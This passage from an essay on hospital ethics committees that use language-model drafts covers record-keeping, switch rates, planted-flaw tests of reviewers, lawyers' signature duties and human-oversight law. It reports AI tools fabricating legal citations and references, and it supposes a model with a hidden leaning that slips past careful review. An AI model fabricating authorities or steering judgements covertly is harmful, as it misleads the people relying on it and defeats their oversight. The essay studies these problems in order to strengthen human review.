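A hospital can hold a manager to account for a twenty-minute limit only if someone can later find out how long the committee spent on the case. A record should let a later reader find out who judged what, on what information and for what reasons. The relative in the ventilation case would want to know all of this, as would an internal reviewer, a court, or a consultant who sees a similar patient next year.

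### Minutes and chart notes

American research boards have the firmest rules. Section 46.115 of title 45 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *IRB records* (2020), requires a board's minutes to show five things:

- who attended
- what actions the board took
- the vote on each action, with the numbers for, against and abstaining
- the basis for requiring changes to a study or disapproving it
- a written summary of the discussion of "controverted issues" and how the board resolved them

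FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), written with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), explains how regulators read the rule. A board must record the numbers for each vote, so "passed unanimously" alone does not comply, but it need not record how each member voted. The minutes must name any outside consultant who attends. The board must keep its minutes for at least three years after the study ends and let federal inspectors copy them. The guidance predates the current federal rules, but OHRP's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings Guidance for Institutions and IRBs* carries a note that the guidance still reflects the office's general thinking.

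These rules require boards to explain objections much more fully than approvals. A board must record its basis for requiring changes to a study or rejecting it, but the five items do not include reasons for approving one. The guidance only recommends a brief rationale for certain findings, such as the level of risk to children. If nobody disagrees, the board also has no controverted issue to summarise. A board could therefore approve a study because a model reported favourably on it, without reading the protocol, and still write minutes that comply in full. It would not have to mention the model in them, although it would have to mention a human consultant who made the same points at the meeting.

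Hospital ethics committees mostly follow professional standards instead. Repenshek and Kuhnel (2020), in *Ethics Documentation in the EMR*, trace how these standards have tightened. In 1998 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) recommended documenting consultations in the patient's record or another permanent record. By 2011 it wanted the medical record to include any consultation that had a material effect on care, except in rare circumstances. The review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* lists clear and thorough documentation among the core skills. It also gives an example of a rare exception, in which clinicians ask whether they may avoid mentioning a treatment option and a note in the chart would reveal the answer. The leaders of the ethics service should then formally review the decision not to inform the patient.

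Many consultants do not meet this standard. Kusterbeck reported a survey of 104 paediatric ethics consultants in which only 32% said they always put a brief note in the electronic record. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the largest American hospital system, had a database with 26 fields to fill in for each case. Some of its ethicists stopped documenting cases altogether, according to *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation*. Any proposal to record more has to take this into account.

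### What to add when a model is involved

A case record should name the model the committee used and give its version, or at least the date and time of use, because vendors update their models. The record can refer to KHI's register of approved tools for the tool's risk tier, its approval date and the person who oversees it.

In the ventilation case, the most important addition to the record is the full prompt, including the case summary, because it contained the error. An investigator who saw only the draft might conclude that the model had made up the absence of relatives. The committee should also keep the model's complete, unedited output so that readers can see what people changed in the final recommendation. It has to save both when it uses the model, because rerunning the prompt a year later may produce a different answer, or the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

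The rest of the record concerns the reviewers. Each writes down a first judgement, in a sentence or two, before opening the draft. After the discussion, each records a final judgement, and anyone whose view has changed explains why. The committee then adds its shared reasons and any dissent. Some services have no votes or dissent to record because a single consultant handles each case. ASBH's draft cites figures showing that 19% of American hospitals generally work this way. In those hospitals, the first judgement may be the only evidence that anyone thought about the patient separately from the model.

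### A specimen record

This invented record is for the original ventilation case. It assumes that the members wrote down their first judgements. A real record would name the members.

| Entry | What the committee recorded |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the hospital withdraw ventilation from a patient who cannot communicate? |
| Facts and their sources | Recovery unlikely (attending physician). No known relatives, no known wishes (admission form; no phone calls made). |
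| Model | Product and version; used by the consultant on 3 March at 16:10 |
| Prompt and case summary | Attached in full |
| Output | Attached unedited; two pages, recommends withdrawal |
| First judgements | Physician, nurse and lawyer: withdraw. Community member: unsure. Chaplain: wait until somebody has looked for family. |
| Changes to the draft | Consultant removed one reference that she could not find. Recommendation unchanged. |
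| Final judgements | Withdraw: 5. Against: 0. Abstaining: 0. |
| Reasons for changed views | Chaplain: "The draft says there is no family." Community member: none given. |
| Committee's reasons | The burdens of ventilation outweigh a small chance of recovery, and nothing suggests that the patient would want to continue. |
| Discussion | 18 minutes |
| Disclosure | No surrogate to inform. The chart note states that a model drafted the recommendation. |

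A reader can quickly find the mistake in the second row, which shows that nobody had looked for relatives beyond the admission form. The chaplain was right to have a doubt but dropped it because of a sentence that the consultant had typed and the model had repeated. The relative could fairly ask the consultant about the summary, the chaplain about the change of mind, and the hospital's managers about the 18 minutes. The record also shows that the model did not invent the premise.

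Writing the record might even have prevented the error, since a consultant who has to enter "no phone calls made" may decide to make a call. The placement of such a warning also matters because some readers will look only at the recommendations and plans at the end, as the Veterans Affairs *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) cautions. In this case, the recommendation itself should have mentioned the unfinished search, for instance by requiring a social worker to try to trace the family first.

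In the case where the model has a hidden leaning, the record would look faultless because everyone at the hospital took care. Someone could detect the leaning only by reading the saved outputs from many such cases together.

### Telling families and researchers

A family that does not know a model was involved will not ask to see the prompt. UC San Diego Health faced a simpler version of this problem with a tool that drafts replies to patients' non-emergency questions, which it began piloting in April 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication*. Each reply drafted this way carries a notice that reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that members of the health system's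 AI committee debated whether they needed the notice, since doctors already used other shortcuts and it might worry patients. They decided to include it, partly because patients may notice that an AI-assisted reply doesn't sound like their doctor.

California law would probably not have required the notice. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025 according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, requires clinics and hospitals to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human when they use generative AI to send patients clinical information. But the text quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) exempts messages that a licensed or certified human has "read and reviewed". If the law covers ethics recommendations at all, a physician on the committee who skimmed the draft might remove the duty to disclose, while a philosopher with no licence or certificate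 who reviewed it carefully might not.

Ethics advice would need different wording from UC San Diego's. "Reviewed and edited" would be untrue if the committee adopted the draft unchanged, and the family needs to know what the model contributed to the judgement. A hospital could write: "A language model drafted this recommendation from our consultant's summary of the case. The members named below considered it and can explain their reasons. You may read the summary and correct it."

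The offer to correct the summary is probably the most useful part, because families can spot a false fact about a patient more easily than a weak argument. *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes* (Childers, Marron and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 20% of patients who read a note about an outpatient visit found a mistake, and 40% of those, or about one reader in twelve, considered it serious.

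Professional guidance supports telling families. The American College of Healthcare Executives advises hospitals to develop procedures for informing patients when AI is involved in decisions about their care, with more disclosure where the AI has more impact. According to Psychiatric Times, the American College of Physicians' position paper similarly ties disclosure to clinical risk. By either standard, a hospital should fully disclose AI's role in a recommendation to withdraw ventilation. KHI's template includes disclosure scripts for staff to read to patients, but these are for tools that listen to conversations and write them up, so an ethics service would need its own. In the ventilation case, the hospital could at least put a notice in the chart, where the relative would later find it.

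Researchers also have an interest in knowing when a board has used a model. When an IRB disapproves a study, it must give the investigator its reasons in writing and allow a response. An investigator who knows that an objection came from a model can check whether the model misread the protocol or applied the wrong rule. A board should also tell investigators before it uses an outside company's model, since protocols often contain unpublished ideas. Boards that ask applicants about their use of AI would find it hard to justify refusing to answer the same question.

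### Privacy, privilege and the fear of lawsuits

The first risk of keeping a full record is to the privacy of the patient and family. A prompt may mention a daughter's drinking or a son's debts, and saving it creates another copy of those details. Under ASBH's draft, an ethics service's internal records should comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A hospital can keep prompts and outputs in its own system, limit who may open them, and train consultants to leave out anything irrelevant to the question.

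American patients can also read most of their clinical notes online for free, under federal rules that took effect in April 2021. Some ethics services have responded by putting their notes behind internal firewalls. Childers and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law permits this, and think it violates the spirit of open notes. They accept a few exceptions, such as a note that would reveal genetic information the patient did not want. But they warn that keeping a second, restricted set of notes could damage trust if patients found out.

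*Peer-review privilege*, a rule in many American states, encourages hospitals to keep a second set of records like this. It keeps the records of certain hospital committees out of lawsuits so that colleagues can criticise each other's work frankly. Its scope varies by state, and it may not cover an ethics committee that advises on a current patient. The patient's chart is not normally protected, so a hospital has a legal reason to write a bland chart note and put anything revealing in the committee's own file, which the relative might never see.

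A cautious lawyer might advise against recording first judgements. A plaintiff's lawyer would surely show the jury the specimen's entry that the chaplain wanted to wait until somebody had looked for family. But having no record is risky too. Ariel Clatty, a clinical ethicist quoted in *Ethics consult can go undocumented to the detriment of ethics department*, warns that medical staff could face liability if a case went to court with no consultation documented. Members may also have to testify about the meeting years later from memory alone.

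One compromise is to keep two records openly. The chart note would contain the facts and their sources, the model's role, the committee's reasons and any dissent. A separate quality file would hold the review times and the members' first judgements, labelled by code number. The federal rule for IRBs, which requires vote counts but not names, is a precedent. The chart note should mention that the quality file exists, and the two should never give different reasons for the recommendation. The drawback is that if the chaplain did not formally dissent, the relative might never learn that anyone had thought of looking for the family.

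### Override rates and switch rates

One record can show what happened to one patient. To find out whether a committee has fallen into rubber-stamping, somebody has to compare many records. Two simple measures help:

override rate = cases in which the committee rejects the model's view / all cases

switch rate = initial disagreements that end with the model's view / all initial disagreements

Suppose a committee reviews 200 cases. In 160 of them, the majority's first judgement matches the model's recommendation and doesn't change. In the other 40, the majority first disagrees with the model, and the committee then adopts the model's view in 36 and keeps its own in four. The override rate is 4/200, or 2%, and the switch rate is 36/40, or 90%.

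The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A second committee might initially disagree with the model in only four cases and keep its own view in all four. Its override rate would also be 2%, but its switch rate would be zero. A hospital that did not record first judgements could not tell these committees apart, and might conclude in both cases that the model was excellent.

Even a 90% switch rate does not prove that the first committee was deferring to the model, because the model may have been right. If it was right in 36 of the 40 disagreements, the committee may have switched exactly when it should have. If it was right in only 20, at least 16 of the 36 switches were mistakes. With ethics advice, usually nobody can tell how often the model was right.

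A hospital could avoid this problem by using closed cases. Reviewers would first record their own judgement of a case. Half would then read a draft that argues for withdrawing treatment, and the other half would read an equally polished draft about the same patient that argues for waiting. If, in each group, nine in ten of those who initially disagreed with their draft changed their minds to agree with it, the model's accuracy could not explain the result, because the two drafts recommend opposite things.

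The example's 20% rate of initial disagreement is invented but may be roughly right. Craig Klugman told Kusterbeck that an older ethics algorithm, which was not a language model, disagreed with human ethicists about 25% of the time. The 200 cases are less realistic. ASBH's draft cites an estimate of 68,000 consultations a year by 27,000 American consultants, or about 2.5 each. Consultants who work in teams take part in more than that, but the average consultant would still need decades to reach 200. Most hospitals would have to pool their records to calculate a meaningful switch rate.

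### Review time and planted flaws

Review time, the interval between opening a draft and approving it, is useful mainly for spotting extremes such as the 1.2 seconds in the Cigna case. Most people need at least three minutes to read a two-page draft of about 800 words, so a member who approved one after 40 seconds almost certainly did not read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the member may have left the file open over lunch, or may have looked at every line and still missed the error, as some inspectors did when they checked circuit boards after a robot.

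*Planted flaws* test the review more directly. A tester inserts a known error into a draft and checks whether the reviewers catch it. The error might be another state's rule on surrogates, or a claim that the patient left no directive when the chart contains one. Because the tester knows the right answer, nobody can excuse a miss by saying the model may have been right. The tests should use closed or invented cases so that no planted error can reach a patient, and members should know that the hospital runs them. Some drafts must be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

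A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. Suppose the reviewers catch all 20 planted flaws. If they miss a share *m* of such flaws, and each flaw is an independent test, their chance of catching all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰. With a miss rate of 14%, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out only miss rates above about 14%. To rule out miss rates above 5%, it would need the reviewers to catch all the flaws in a test of 59.

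The test also covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought to plant. Factual and legal errors are easy to plant, but an argument that gives too little weight to the chance of finding a relative is much harder, because the tester would first have to get other ethicists to agree that it was a flaw. Reviewers could therefore catch every planted flaw and still approve the draft in the hidden-leaning case.

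ASBH's draft argues that a process is worth measuring when research has linked it to an outcome that matters, as with the routine steps that prevent pneumonia in ventilated patients. The length of a consultation note is easy to measure, but there is no evidence that longer notes mean better consultations. The draft concedes that healthcare ethics has not yet established outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable. A hospital should therefore review the cases when its switch rate is high, but should not set a target for the rate.

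### Records without thought behind them

Targets would also encourage members to change what they write. Suppose the committee with the 90% switch rate learns that managers are watching that rate. In 30 of the 36 cases where members would have recorded a disagreement and then switched, they now write "unsure" as their first judgement. That leaves ten recorded disagreements and six switches, so the switch rate falls to 60% even though members review cases the same way as before. Counting "unsure" separately would reveal the change, but not the reason for it.

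A member can also have a model write the reasons. Charts contained ready-made reasoning before language models existed. In *Clinical ethics consult needs to be in the chart*, the bioethicist Nancy Dubler describes a template with short, prewritten discussions of common issues, such as a patient's capacity, so that consultants don't start from nothing each time. Those discussions are general, and a reader who sees them in several charts will recognise them. But a model can write a new explanation, specific to the patient, of why the chaplain stopped wanting to wait, and a later reader couldn't tell that the chaplain never thought it. The chair could find out by asking the chaplain to say, without notes, what fact would have changed the decision.

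Filling in the form can replace thinking about the patient, especially if the form is long. Repenshek and Kuhnel describe templates that replaced most free text with drop-down menus, partly to avoid risky variation in patients' records. Menus make records easier to compare and quicker to complete, but a member who picks "agree with draft" doesn't have to state a reason. If a committee has time for only a few sentences of free text, they should cover where the facts came from and why anyone changed their mind.

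A hospital can also use a thorough record to defend itself. It could show a court the model's version number, five first judgements and a completed form, and argue that it had followed its own procedure. In the ventilation case, a reader would have to check the second row of the same file to learn that nobody made a phone call. If the hospital's lawyers are the first outsiders to open the file, and do so after a complaint, they will look for whatever helps the defence.

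It would help if people with no part in the case routinely reviewed it. ASBH's draft reports that many ethics services already present all their consultations to the hospital's ethics committee afterwards for comment. Where the committee made the recommendation, ethicists from another hospital could review the case instead. Reviewers should read the case summary and form a view before they see the model's output. One of them might then ask who had looked for the patient's relatives, which would be too late to help this patient but could help the next one without a known family.

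## What a signature can and cannot do

A sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that they have reviewed a recommendation and adopt it. It has to come before the physician acts on the recommendation, whereas an outside review may come months after the patient has died. Signatures take little effort and hospitals already collect many of them, so a hospital that worries about who answers for a model's draft will naturally ask for a signature on that too.

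### What the chair does by signing

If the committee's chair signs the recommendation in the ventilation case, the relative knows whom to ask. By signing, the chair also states that a review took place, adopts the draft's reasons, and becomes someone the hospital, a professional body or a court might sanction.

A signature identifies a chair who can be disciplined, but it doesn't show whether the chair reviewed the draft or whether the reasons are really the chair's own. Those depend on what the chair did before signing. A chair who never opened the draft is as easy to find and discipline as one who spent the evening on it. A hospital that mainly wants a name and someone to discipline can get both from an unread draft, and the signer may then become a moral crumple zone.

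Lawyers' signatures on court papers acquired these functions slowly. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the requirement to English courts in the time of Thomas More, when it mainly ensured that litigants hired a lawyer and used the proper form. The idea that signing also certifies something about the merits of a claim apparently emerged in the 1800s, with the American judge Joseph Story. Richmond complains that lawyers still too often sign by rote. A committee chair may similarly think that signing confirms only that the meeting happened, while the relative assumes that the chair agrees with every word.

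### The duty behind a lawyer's signature

No study of sign-off on ethics recommendations appears to exist. Court filings are the best-documented substitute, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, the signer is known, and judges publish how they respond when a cited case doesn't exist.

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every court paper in their own name, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, anyone who presents a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Under an older version, signing also certified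 that the signer had read the paper. According to the committee note in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the drafters removed that provision as unnecessary because the other duties "obviously require" reading.

A signer cannot hand this duty to someone else. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed papers alleging a forgery without investigating it properly, and the trial judge imposed a $100,000 sanction on his firm. The justices held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed a sanction only against the lawyer who signed. By signing, a lawyer represents "that he personally has applied his own judgment", and the court wanted him to know that the responsibility was his alone. In dissent, Justice Marshall agreed that a court needs one named person who can answer questions about a paper, but he saw no reason why only that person should pay,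 since a firm at risk of sanctions would watch its lawyers more closely. The rule has since moved towards Marshall's view, and a court must now hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Two years later, in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the duty to clients who sign. A publisher's president had signed an application accusing a competitor of copying ten deliberately false entries from its directories. A judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses in those entries and found that nine of the ten contained no false information. A similar check might have changed the recommendation in the ventilation case.

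Ethics committees could borrow a standard from Rule 11. Richmond explains that judges assess what the signer knew or should have known at the time, without hindsight. By that standard, the relative's appearance does not in itself show that the chair was wrong to sign. The chair's failure to ask who had searched does count against the chair, because a reasonable person would have asked.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative AI. It is advisory, but courts and state bars take it seriously. Under the opinion, lawyers may not leave work that needs professional judgement entirely to a model, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts may not need to read every remaining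 contract in full. A committee could rely on a similar test for policy summaries, but not for a draft's moral argument, because it has no correct answers to compare the argument with.

The tool's reputation doesn't reduce the duty. In *Farris*, a 2026 case, a lawyer had used a research product from Westlaw, a major legal publisher. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify what they submit "no matter the tools attorneys use", as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports.

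### What happens to people who sign fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about court filings that contain material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases in the database on 23 November 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025) reported 712.

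Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal fees. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain.

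Courts sometimes go much further. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case as a sanction and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered the AI use. Judges also consider how lawyers behave after someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less.

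A Delaware case from the same year, *Leiske v. Kidd*, is especially relevant to committees. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in January the defendants complained of made-up quotations and made-up points of law in a brief from the other side. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise it and had not checked the citations, and he filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The errors were harder to spot because the cited cases were real. The lawyer led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court did not sanction the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

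The policy and the training did not prevent the error, though they may have helped the firm avoid a sanction. Correcting the brief properly would have meant opening the cases and checking whether they supported the argument. A consultant makes the same kind of false correction when she deletes a reference she cannot find but keeps the sentence it supported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the case with the $110,204 bill, an Oregon federal court called a similar deletion a cover-up.

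In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, explained flawed rulings in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. An intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's opinion, and a law clerk had used Perplexity on Wingate's order. Both rulings had gone out under the judge's name before the usual review. Wingate said his chambers would now have a second person review each draft and would attach printed copies of the cited cases. Attaching the copies requires someone to find each case, though it doesn't prove that anyone has read it.

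These rulings resemble ethics recommendations more closely than lawyers' briefs do, because the person who signs a ruling decides the matter. The decision itself can also be overturned. Charlotin lists a Québec arbitrator's award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. In May, Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order over fabricated and misrepresented cases, and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A hospital could likewise set aside a recommendation that nobody had properly reviewed, but only if it found out before the physician acted on it, for example by withdrawing a ventilator.

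### Whether sanctions deter careless signing

Charlotin's count has been falling recently. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. One possible explanation is that three years of fines have taught people to check.

The latest counts will probably rise, because judges rule weeks or months after a filing and decisions can take time to reach the database. A judge can also discover an invented case in seconds, while a false account of a real case, as in *Leiske*, may go unnoticed. If errors are shifting from invented cases to false accounts of real ones, the count would fall without any improvement in checking.

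AI use in legal work has meanwhile grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

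Growth in use means that the rate of recorded fabrications fell more than the count did. Suppose people filed 10,000 AI-assisted papers in the first quarter and 15,000 in the third. The share with a recorded fabrication would then have fallen from 4.6% (462/10,000) to 2.5% (376/15,000). The count fell by less than a fifth, but the rate would have almost halved. That would suggest an improvement, but it wouldn't show whether the signers or the software had improved.

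Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* presents contrary evidence from a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant worsening, and newer models cited more cases per document, which gives signers more to check. However, GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and many lawyers use paid tools that search real case law.

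Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be a fairer test of deterrence. Both groups benefit when models improve, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so a steeper fall among lawyers would suggest that sanctions work. The quarterly figures don't separate the two groups. In Vaquill's annual figures, American cases involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Sanctions may have slowed that rise, but they did not stop it. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's state bar association, concludes that lawyers have not heeded the warnings.

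Ethics committees should expect less from the threat of punishment than courts do. A lawyer who signs a false citation faces an opponent who has good reason to check it. A committee usually has no opponent, and nobody can look up whether it gave enough weight to the chance of finding a relative.

### Why a model cannot sign

Scientific journals do not accept a model as an author because it cannot take responsibility for a text. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically review it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A model can draft very well, but it cannot meet the last condition.

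In *Doing ethics with AI*, Brian Earp (2025), who helped write the proposal for language models in research boards, challenges a weak point in these rules. He imagines a senior academic who has the idea for a paper, discusses the outline, reviews a draft and makes some edits, while a postdoctoral researcher does nearly all the writing. Journals normally accept the senior academic as an author. If a language model replaces the postdoc as a "junior author", has the human still done enough to count as an author?

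A senior author who reviews a postdoc's draft seems to meet the ICMJE conditions for authorship, provided that the review was genuinely critical. The same applies to a chair who signs a model's draft. But a postdoc can defend the paper when the senior author can't. When a model writes the draft, only the person who signs it can answer for the text, so a light review is no longer tolerable.

Accepting responsibility doesn't guarantee that authors check their papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Human authors had put their names to those papers. The invented references were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. Larger teams may catch more errors or use AI less, and the audit cannot separate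 these two explanations.

### Experiments on accountability and checking

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a second study using a simulated flight task, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the computer aid failed to report, and wrongly followed the aid less often.

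In an earlier and less encouraging experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. The feeling may have caused the checking, or careful pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. Committee members are also professionals, and one more line to sign may not change how they work.

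Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, helps explain why results differ. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must not know what their audience thinks, and must believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend their decision.

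An ordinary signature does badly by these standards. The chair signs at the end, after reading the model's draft and hearing colleagues agree with it, and may know that intensive care staff want an answer that day. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, a chair in this position is likely to come up with better excuses instead of checking the draft more carefully. A hospital would do better to tell committee members, before they see any draft, that an outside ethicist may ask how they reached their view.

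The review also distinguishes accountability for a process from accountability for its outcome. People accountable only for outcomes often become more defensive and may stick with failing decisions. However, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) found that people accountable for getting predictions right became more accurate than people accountable for thinking well. Unlike forecasters, ethics committees seldom learn whether they were right, so they can usually be held accountable only for their process.

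None of these experiments used a language model, and none appears to have tested accountability for checking a model's moral advice. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms rather than measured them. It also found that calls for human oversight rarely specify who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A policy that requires only "sign-off by the ethics committee" specifies none of these.

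### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and made two criticisms. The first is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling one from the other. The second is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can avoid defending an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when the algorithm fails.

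Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show why using it is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and, if it chose, reject it.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price partly agree in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), where they argue that lawmakers often set people up to fail by adding them to automated processes without deciding what they should do there. They describe nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing a process down, and taking the blame. A person suited to one role may be useless in another. A chaplain who meets the family can treat them with respect but may be unable to catch a legal error. A chair who signs forty recommendations in an afternoon can take the blame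 for them but has no time to correct them.

One good reply to Green is that reviewers do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could see that the score did not fit. A committee member would need to have read the chart, not only the draft, to be in a similar position.

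Removing the human reviewers would also make no sense in ethics, since a hospital with no committee would have nobody to give reasons to the family. The realistic alternative is a committee without the model. Green's demand for evidence still seems right. A hospital could test its reviewers on drafts with planted flaws before it lets them sign real ones. If they caught few of the flaws, their signatures would make the model's advice look safer than it was, and the hospital should go back to writing its own drafts.

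### Real and token involvement in data protection law

European law has a test for whether a human took part in a decision or merely signed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

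Courts have reasoned similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the decision properly, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

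SCHUFA's defence resembles the reasoning in the ventilation case, in which the model only drafted, the committee only advised and the physician relied on the committee. By analogy, a model's draft might count as an automated decision if the committee adopted it unread and the physician followed it. The hospital would then have difficulty complying with Article 22, which allows such decisions to use health data only with explicit consent, which a patient who cannot communicate cannot give, or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

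The analogy is untested, and a hospital would have good arguments against it. The consultant chose the facts and edited the text, and the judgment concerned a calculated probability, not an argument that readers can assess. If five people had really discussed the patient, the recommendation would almost certainly fall outside Article 22. The rule is also little help in research ethics, because approving a study is not normally a decision about a particular person. American hospitals face no general federal equivalent. Even where Article 22 doesn't apply, it is useful to check whether the person signing had the authority, competence and information to decide differently.

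### Conditions for a valid sign-off

Four conditions follow from this evidence. A hospital can test each of them, though nobody has yet shown that meeting them improves ethics advice.

| Condition | How to test it | In the original ventilation case |
|---|---|---|
| The signer can refuse | Send a draft with a planted flaw. A refusal should stop the recommendation without anybody else's permission or any penalty. | Members could vote no, but the draft gave them no other plan for the patient. |
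| The signer has enough time | Time a careful reviewer who reads the chart and makes the necessary calls, then compare this with the time allowed. | Twenty minutes was too short to look for relatives. |
| The signer made a first judgement | Check that the signer recorded a view before opening the draft. | The members read the draft first. |
| The signer can defend the reasons without the model | In a sample of cases, a colleague changes one fact and asks the signer, without notes, what follows. | "What if the patient has a sister?" would have exposed the missing search. |

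If a sign-off fails any of these tests, the signature still identifies somebody, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a review. In an overnight emergency, the on-call ethicist may not have time for a full review. The hospital should then mark the advice as provisional, keep treatment going where possible, and have someone review the advice fully the next day.

The wording should also let signers limit what they vouch for. One member might write, "I read the chart and recorded my own view before I saw the draft. I agree with the recommendation. I did not check whether anyone had looked for relatives." If all five members had to state truthfully whether they had checked this, they would probably notice that none of them had.

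The number of signers also matters. If only the chair signs, the relative has one person to question, and the chair knows that nobody else will catch a mistake. But the chair cannot personally verify the prognosis, the law and the search, and would be blamed for a mistake in any of them. If all five members sign the same sentence, the relative can question any of them, but each member can assume that another did the checking, and the experiments on shared responsibility suggest that some will. A shared signature can also hide disagreement, because the chaplain's name would appear under the recommendation without the chaplain's doubts.

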